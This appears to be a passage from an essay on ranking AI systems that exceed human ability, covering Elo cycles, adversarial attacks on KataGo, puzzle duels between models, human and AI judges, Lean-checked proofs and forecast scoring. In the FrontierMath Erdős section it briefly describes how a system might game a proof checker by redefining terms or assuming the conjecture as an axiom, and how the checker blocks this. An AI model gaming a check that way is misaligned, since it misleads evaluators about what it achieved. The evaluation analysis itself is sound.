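A larger *K* gives each game more weight, so a rating reflects fewer games, roughly the last 40 when *K* is 10 and the last 10 when *K* is 40. With thousands of players on the ladder, somebody has quite likely just had ten very good games. The lead hardly changes, but a reader who saw only the last row would be much less sure that the agent was the best player. Straka and colleagues also used a second rating system, OpenSkill, at three settings, and for regular players the chance was below 3 per cent at each.

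The Generals.io agent is called superhuman because it led the official standings and every recalculated rating, won more than half its games against every rating group, and beat the two strongest humans. Readers can disagree with that use of the word, but its meaning here is exact, and anyone can check the claim because all the games are public. The claim is also much weaker than it would be for a chess engine. The agent lost about a quarter of its games against the best human, whereas the best human chess player would do well to draw against Stockfish. Part of the difference comes from the game, since Generals.io players have to guess what their opponent is doing, and even an excellent player will sometimes guess wrong.

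A match would show how the agent does against a second superhuman agent, which comparing it with people doesn't show. Straka and colleagues already use matches this way during development. Late in training, they played the latest version of the agent against a version that averaged its settings over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. The averaged version was 32 Elo points ahead over 1,500 games. A difference of that size would have been very hard to detect by watching the two versions play people.

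### Cycles

Elo ratings use one number per player to predict results. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues pointed out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that this fails when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Majority votes across several tests can also produce cycles, but this kind arises within a single task, because each system's style suits one opponent and not another.

Suppose system A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, with the stronger side winning 70 per cent of the games in each pairing. If they all play each other equally often, each wins 50 per cent of its games overall, and Elo gives them equal ratings. Elo then predicts a 50 per cent win rate for every pairing, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

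The ratings also depend on who takes part. If a second copy of C joins, and all four play each other equally often, B averages 57 per cent, each C 50 and A 43, so B comes first. If the newcomer is a copy of A instead, C comes first. A company could move a system up the table without improving it, by entering more of the opponents it beats.

Go has a well-known cycle that includes a superhuman program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) describes an attacking program that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. KataGo easily beats the best humans, but the attacker is poor at Go, and human amateurs can beat it. Based only on the games between the two programs, Elo would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo, and the amateurs would have to be higher still.

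KataGo's developers could train it to resist that attacker, but this doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), from some of the same researchers, tests three kinds of defence. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

Ranking programs by their average result and by their worst result can give opposite orders. KataGo's rating measures how well it plays against ordinary opponents, and by that measure it is the better Go player and a single weakness shouldn't count for much. The worst result matters more than the average if we want to know whether a program is safe to rely on when somebody is trying to beat it. KataGo's worst result is a score of about 3 per cent, against an opponent that would finish near the bottom of most tournaments.

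If superintelligent system A beats superintelligent system B in nearly every contest between them, A may be better in general, or it may have found one weakness that no other opponent would exploit. To tell which, we would need to test both against a variety of other opponents, including some strong ones, but there might not be many strong opponents available.

### Contests between general systems

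Stockfish, KataGo and the Generals.io agent can each play only one kind of game, and a superintelligence would have to be good at nearly everything. General-purpose models can play games too. Kaggle, a data-science website owned by Google, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament for eight language models, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. This shows that o3 was better than Grok 4 at chess at the time, but it doesn't establish which was more capable overall, since Stockfish would have beaten both and can only play chess.

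Playing systems against each other removes the maximum score that limits a fixed test. An arena could add more games, but somebody would then have to choose them and decide how much each one counts, which brings back all the difficulties of combining tests.

Most of what people want from a superintelligence also isn't a zero-sum contest. Ismail discusses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop and keep the larger share of a pot of money, or continue and let the pot grow. If both players reason backwards from the last move, the first player stops at once. In a ten-move version, stopping at once earns the first player 2, while playing on can earn a player as much as 12. In experiments with long centipede games, most people continue at their first opportunity.

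A system that always stops as soon as it can will finish ahead of any opponent that plays on, so it would do well in a win-loss table. But it would earn much less than two ordinary people who trust each other for a while. Ismail concludes that in games like this it isn't always clear what "superhuman" means, which is why his definition relies partly on human experts. We could rank systems by their total earnings across many partners, but those earnings depend on how cooperative the partners are.

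In another kind of contest, the systems set problems for each other. *The Token Games* (2026) revives sixteenth-century mathematical duels, in which scholars challenged each other with problems. One language model writes a puzzle as a short computer program, and its opponent has to find an input that makes the program return "true". Running the program checks the answer, so the contest needs no human examiner. Ten leading models played these duels, and their Elo ratings ranked them in much the same order as existing benchmarks, including a set of expert-written questions called Humanity's Last Exam. The duels also tested how well the models write puzzles, which ordinary benchmarks don't, and the models were not very good at it.

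The agreement is encouraging because it suggests that the duels measure something similar to the human-written questions, and the duels could continue after people run out of questions. But the agreement was found in models that people can still test in other ways. If two superintelligent systems played each other and the result disagreed with every older benchmark, we wouldn't know which to believe.

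A system could also spoil the contest by multiplying two enormous prime numbers and asking its opponent to find them from the product. It would know the answer, but it might be no better than its opponent at working it out. If both systems did this, neither would solve the other's puzzles, and every duel would be a draw. One remedy would be to give each puzzle, without the answer, to a fresh copy of the system that wrote it, and count the puzzle only if the copy can solve it. Each system would then set problems within its own ability, and the one that solved more of its opponent's problems would be ahead.

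That should work for factorising numbers, fixing software and proving theorems in a form that a computer can verify. It wouldn't work for advising a government or planning a hospital, because no program can check whether the advice is good. For such tasks, many chatbot leaderboards ask people to vote for the better of two answers and calculate Elo-style ratings from the votes, so the ratings again depend on human judges.

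## Can people tell which of two systems is better when both surpass them?

A voter can pick the better of two answers only by noticing what makes it better. This is easy when one chatbot gets a date wrong, but much harder when two systems have each designed a national power grid and checking either design would take a team of engineers a year. A voter who knows far less than either system may think both designs look excellent and choose the one that is better written.

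### What votes measure

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena compute Elo-style ratings from the votes of visitors, who type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose one. The gap between two systems' ratings therefore depends on how often voters can tell which answer is better, as well as on how much better it is. Suppose A's answer is always better than B's, but voters notice this only one time in ten and otherwise vote at random. A gets the 10 per cent of votes where the voter notices and half of the other 90 per cent. That makes 55 per cent, which gives A a lead of 35 rating points. If voters notice only one time in fifty, A's lead is 7 points, although neither system has changed.

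Votes can also rank the systems in the wrong order, because people who can't tell which answer is better may not choose at random. Suppose 10 per cent of voters can tell that A is better, and the other 90 per cent choose B 60 per cent of the time because its tone is friendlier. A then gets 10 + 36 = 46 per cent of the votes, and B leads by 8 points. Collecting more votes would only make us more confident in the wrong ranking.

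*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the questions people ask on such sites tend to be simple, and that people can manipulate the results. Two superintelligent systems would probably both answer a simple question perfectly, so voters would have little to judge except style.

Experts can see more than casual voters. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought thirty experts together for two days in October 2026 to grade anonymised solutions to ten problems. ProofCouncil, a system built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Astra alone solved seven for $36, and a system based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none.

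So expert judges can still tell strong systems apart, but all ten problems had known solutions of 12 pages or fewer. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a 1,147-page proof by an OpenAI model about the equations behind particle physics. OpenAI has not published the proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

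*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, human judges may need a model's help to find mistakes. This can work well when a mistake is hard to find but easy to confirm. If B points out that A's bridge design puts a 12-tonne load on a cable rated for 10 tonnes, an engineer can check that in minutes. But a judge who relies on the two systems to criticise each other learns only about the mistakes they find and report, and the system that is better at finding mistakes may not be better at design.

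### AI judges

We could instead ask other AI systems to judge. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had four models score 70 one-page research proposals by student teams from 1 to 5, and compared their scores with a human panel's. GPT-4.1's scores differed from the panel's average by 0.48 points, compared with 0.57 for the typical human reviewer.

GPT-4.1 did less well at ranking proposals on the same research question. It chose the panel's favourite for 55 per cent of the questions, compared with 70 per cent for individual reviewers. Qwen 2.5 72B nearly matched the reviewers on scores, with an average difference of 0.58, but it put only 60 per cent of pairs in the same order as the panel, when chance would give about 50 per cent. A judge can give accurate scores and still rank proposals poorly. If most proposals deserve about 3.5, a judge who gives every proposal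 3.5 will usually be close, but identical scores don't rank the proposals.

The comparison slightly favours the humans, because each reviewer's own score is part of the panel's average. The four AI judges were also older than the leading models of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But GPT-4.1 scored proposals written with AI help an average of 0.13 points higher than the others, while the human panel gave both groups the same average. That bias could matter a great deal for ranking AI systems.

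Agreement with people is also the wrong target for a judge once the work surpasses them. A judge that understood two designs better than the human panel would sometimes disagree with the panel. A bad judge would too, so disagreement alone wouldn't show which kind we had.

Questions with known answers avoid this problem. Nie and colleagues gave AI judges 500 answers to very hard exam questions without showing them the correct answers. The most precise judge, which required two models to agree after several rounds of checks, classified 85.4 per cent of the answers correctly. The published figures imply that only 65 of the 500 answers were correct, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been right 87 per cent of the time. Of the 40 answers the most precise judge accepted, 16 were correct.

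They also used six judges of varying strength to rank five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each came first under at least one judge. Simple judges overrated models from their own company. o3 was worse than Gemini at answering the questions but better at judging answers. The strongest judge got the order right, but we know this only because the exam had an answer key.

### Questions nobody has answered

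Nie and colleagues developed these judges for UQ, a set of 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about three million such questions and kept those that were at least two years old, popular, clear and apparently difficult. The questions range from open problems in mathematics to identifying a science-fiction book from a partial plot. People wanted the answers, so a correct one is useful regardless of what it shows about the model.

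The strongest model in August 2025, o3-pro, gave answers that passed the AI judges on 75 of the 500 questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 25. Human experts checked 46 of o3-pro's answers and found four correct, and checked ten of Gemini's and found three correct. If the unchecked answers were right at the same rates, o3-pro would have about 6.5 correct answers and Gemini 7.5, so o3-pro's lead with the AI judges may not mean that it answered more questions correctly.

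Neither estimate is reliable. The experts found it easier to show that an answer was wrong than that it was right, so the answers they checked were not a fair sample. Across all the models, they checked answers to 91 questions and confirmed answers to ten of them. Nie and colleagues write that UQ "offers little ranking power until solutions accumulate". Its ranking power should improve as models solve more questions, but somebody must still be able to recognise each correct solution.

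### Answers that are easy to check

Some work is hard to do but easy to check. A difficult sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits. The checker doesn't need to be good at sudoku, so people could use this method to compare two systems that are both far better at it than any person.

Some open problems in mathematics work the same way. They ask for a particular object, such as a network with certain properties, and a short program can test any candidate. Epoch AI has built a set of such problems, and its *About FrontierMath* explains that the set includes only problems whose solutions a computer can verify, so that nobody has to read every AI-generated proof. These checks can fail too, and Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because the checking programs weren't good enough at recognising correct solutions. Epoch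 also estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems have no solution of the required form.

Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which is harder to check. Mathematicians can have a computer check such a proof by writing it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, with every definition and step made explicit. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few standard axioms. This check doesn't require understanding why the proof works, and it is the same for a proof by a superintelligent system as for one by a student.

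Someone still has to check that the Lean statement means what mathematicians think it means. A team led by Anders Hansen examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and found that the Lean version did not match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem by a different argument. The kernel's check therefore supports the Lean proof but not the paper.

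Writing a proof in Lean can also take much more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page AI proof that became 1.2 million lines of Lean code. The 18-page version could cite a deep theorem in a sentence, but nobody had proved that theorem in Lean, so the code had to include a proof from scratch. If B is better at Lean, it might finish more Lean proofs than A even when A is the better mathematician.

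### How much do two solved problems show?

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to compare five AI systems on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Each system had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

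A system might cheat by redefining a word in the conjecture to make it trivially true, or by adding the conjecture itself as an axiom. To prevent this, the checker accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the original statement from Lean's three standard axioms. It also rechecks the whole proof with the kernel on a separate, clean copy of Lean.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also solved a third one, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because solving it cost $405 at Astra's actual prices.

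Astra's solutions are impressive mathematics, but its score of 3 per cent on the 68 conjectures is weak evidence that it is better than the four systems that solved none. A system with a 3 per cent chance of solving each conjecture would still solve none of them about 13 per cent of the time. The results also don't rank those four systems against each other, even if one nearly finished a proof and another made no progress.

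Repeat attempts strengthen the case for Astra. It solved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. With larger budgets, it also solved three other conjectures, each in half or fewer of its attempts. So Astra would probably score two again at $300, though a single run on a larger budget might score anywhere from two to five. Adamczewski and Bloom report no repeat attempts for the other four systems, so one of them might have solved a conjecture on a second try.

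A more secure ranking needs more problems. If A can solve 10 per cent of such conjectures and B can solve 5 per cent, and the results are independent, it would take about 220 conjectures for the expected gap to be twice its standard error. Bloom found only 68 suitable ones among 652 open Erdős problems. Seven of the 68 concern the same kind of set of numbers, so one new idea might solve several at once, and the results might not be independent.

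The number of unsolved conjectures is also shrinking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the results, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release from OpenAI. Future models may learn these proofs in training. To address this, Epoch leaves out any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and compares all the models on the rest. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves fewer conjectures, and they are the ones the strongest systems have so far failed to solve.

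The OpenAI release shows why the fixed conditions matter. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts, three of which OpenAI has since withdrawn. None of those three had a Lean proof. *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (ETV Bharat, 2026) adds that other experts had not reviewed all the work. The model may well be a much better mathematician than Astra, but to measure its lead we would have to give both the same problems and budget.

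### Forecasts and the Brier score

Outside mathematics, we can compare two systems by their forecasts without understanding how the systems make them. We ask both for the probability of an event, such as a government losing an election, and the judge then only has to find out whether it happened.

To compare the forecasts we need a proper scoring rule, under which stating one's true probabilities gives the best expected score. The best-known is the Brier score. If a system gives an event a probability of *q*, its penalty is (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup> if the event happens and *q*<sup>2</sup> if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For an event that happens with probability *p*, the expected penalty is

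*p*(1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)*q*<sup>2</sup> = (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + *p*(1 − *p*).

A forecaster can change only the first term on the right, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Simpler rules can reward exaggeration. For example, if the penalty were just the distance between the forecast and the result, a forecaster who believed an event had a 90 per cent chance would expect a penalty of 0.18 for forecasting 90 per cent and only 0.10 for forecasting 100 per cent.

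Suppose A and B forecast events that happen 90 per cent of the time, and each forecast is penalised by its squared error. A always says 0.9 and B always says 0.8. A's expected penalty is 0.09 and B's is 0.10, so A is better by 0.01 per question on average. But on any one question, A does better by 0.03 if the event happens and worse by 0.17 if it doesn't. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.06, so it takes 144 independent questions for A's expected lead to reach two standard errors.

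Better forecasters are harder to separate. If B's forecast is 0.89 instead of 0.8, its expected penalty is only 0.0001 more than A's, and by the same calculation it takes 14,400 questions to tell them apart. The questions also have to be independent. A hundred questions about one election may all depend on the same late scandal, in which case we learn little more from them than from one question.

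A's penalty of 0.09 isn't the best possible. A system with a better model of the events might be able to identify which ones would not happen, and its penalty could approach zero. So the Brier score can still distinguish two systems after both have passed every human forecaster, as long as the future is partly predictable and neither system has reached the limit of what can be predicted.

The best human forecasters were still ahead of AI systems in October 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its test ForecastBench. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, had a Brier score of 0.081 after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions (lower is better). The best AI system tested, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

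The choice of scoring rule can also change the order of two systems. Suppose two events both happen. A gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, and B gave each 0.7. A's total Brier penalty is 0.25 and B's is 0.18, so B is ahead. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, gives a penalty of −ln(*q*) when an event happens, where *q* is the probability the system gave it. A's total is then 0.70 and B's is 0.71, so A is ahead. Both rules reward honesty, but they weight errors differently. The choice of questions can also affect the order, because A might be better at forecasting elections and B at forecasting epidemics.

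### Checking a system against itself

We can check today whether a system's forecasts about 2050 contradict each other, even though we can't yet use their accuracy to rank it against another system. If a system gives a party a 60 per cent chance of winning an election and a 60 per cent chance of not winning it, we know before the election that at least one of those numbers is wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this idea to chess, forecasting and legal decisions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They found that a strong chess engine could give opposite assessments of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get better and later get worse, even though a record changes only when somebody beats it. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record. Each contradiction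 reveals a mistake even if no human could have given the right answer.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues extended the method by calculating how much money a trader could make from a system's contradictions. Suppose a system gives each of two rival candidates a 60 per cent chance of winning. For each candidate, the trader sells it a 60-cent bet that pays a dollar if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, so the profit is at least 20 cents whoever wins. The trader's profit can be used to measure different kinds of contradiction in the same unit. Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores.

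Checking consistency is therefore a useful early warning, but a consistent system can still be wrong. Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening. System A gives the event 10 per cent and its opposite 90 per cent, so it is consistent, but its expected Brier penalty is 0.73 for each forecast. System B gives the event 90 per cent and its opposite 15 per cent, which add up to more than 100, but its expected penalties are only 0.09 and 0.0925, so B is the much better forecaster. Developers could also remove contradictions without making a system more accurate, for example by having it always calculate the chance of "no" as one minus the chance of "yes".

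### Strategy and judgement over decades

A Lean proof can show that a system solved a problem, but not that it can find problems worth solving. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. They also quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that it is often much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) than to prove them. To decide which of two systems asks better questions, mathematicians would have to see what the questions lead to, and that can take decades.

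Advice on strategy is even harder to compare. Suppose a government asks A and B each for a plan to pay for pensions over the next thirty years. No program can check either plan, and voters or AI judges may prefer the one that sounds more convincing. Both plans may be consistent, so a consistency check may not separate them. The government can adopt only one plan, so nobody will find out how the other would have done. A good plan might also fail because of a war, and a poor one might succeed because the economy grew quickly. If it took 144 independent results to tell the two advisers apart, as in the forecasting example, collecting them at one plan every thirty years would take more than 4,000 years.

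The government could get some evidence sooner by asking both systems to forecast next year's birth rate and tax revenue, or by testing their plans in a simulated economy. Either test would help rule out a bad adviser. But the system that forecasts best may not choose the best retirement age. And if both systems understand the economy better than the people who built the simulation, the better plan may rely on something the simulation leaves out.
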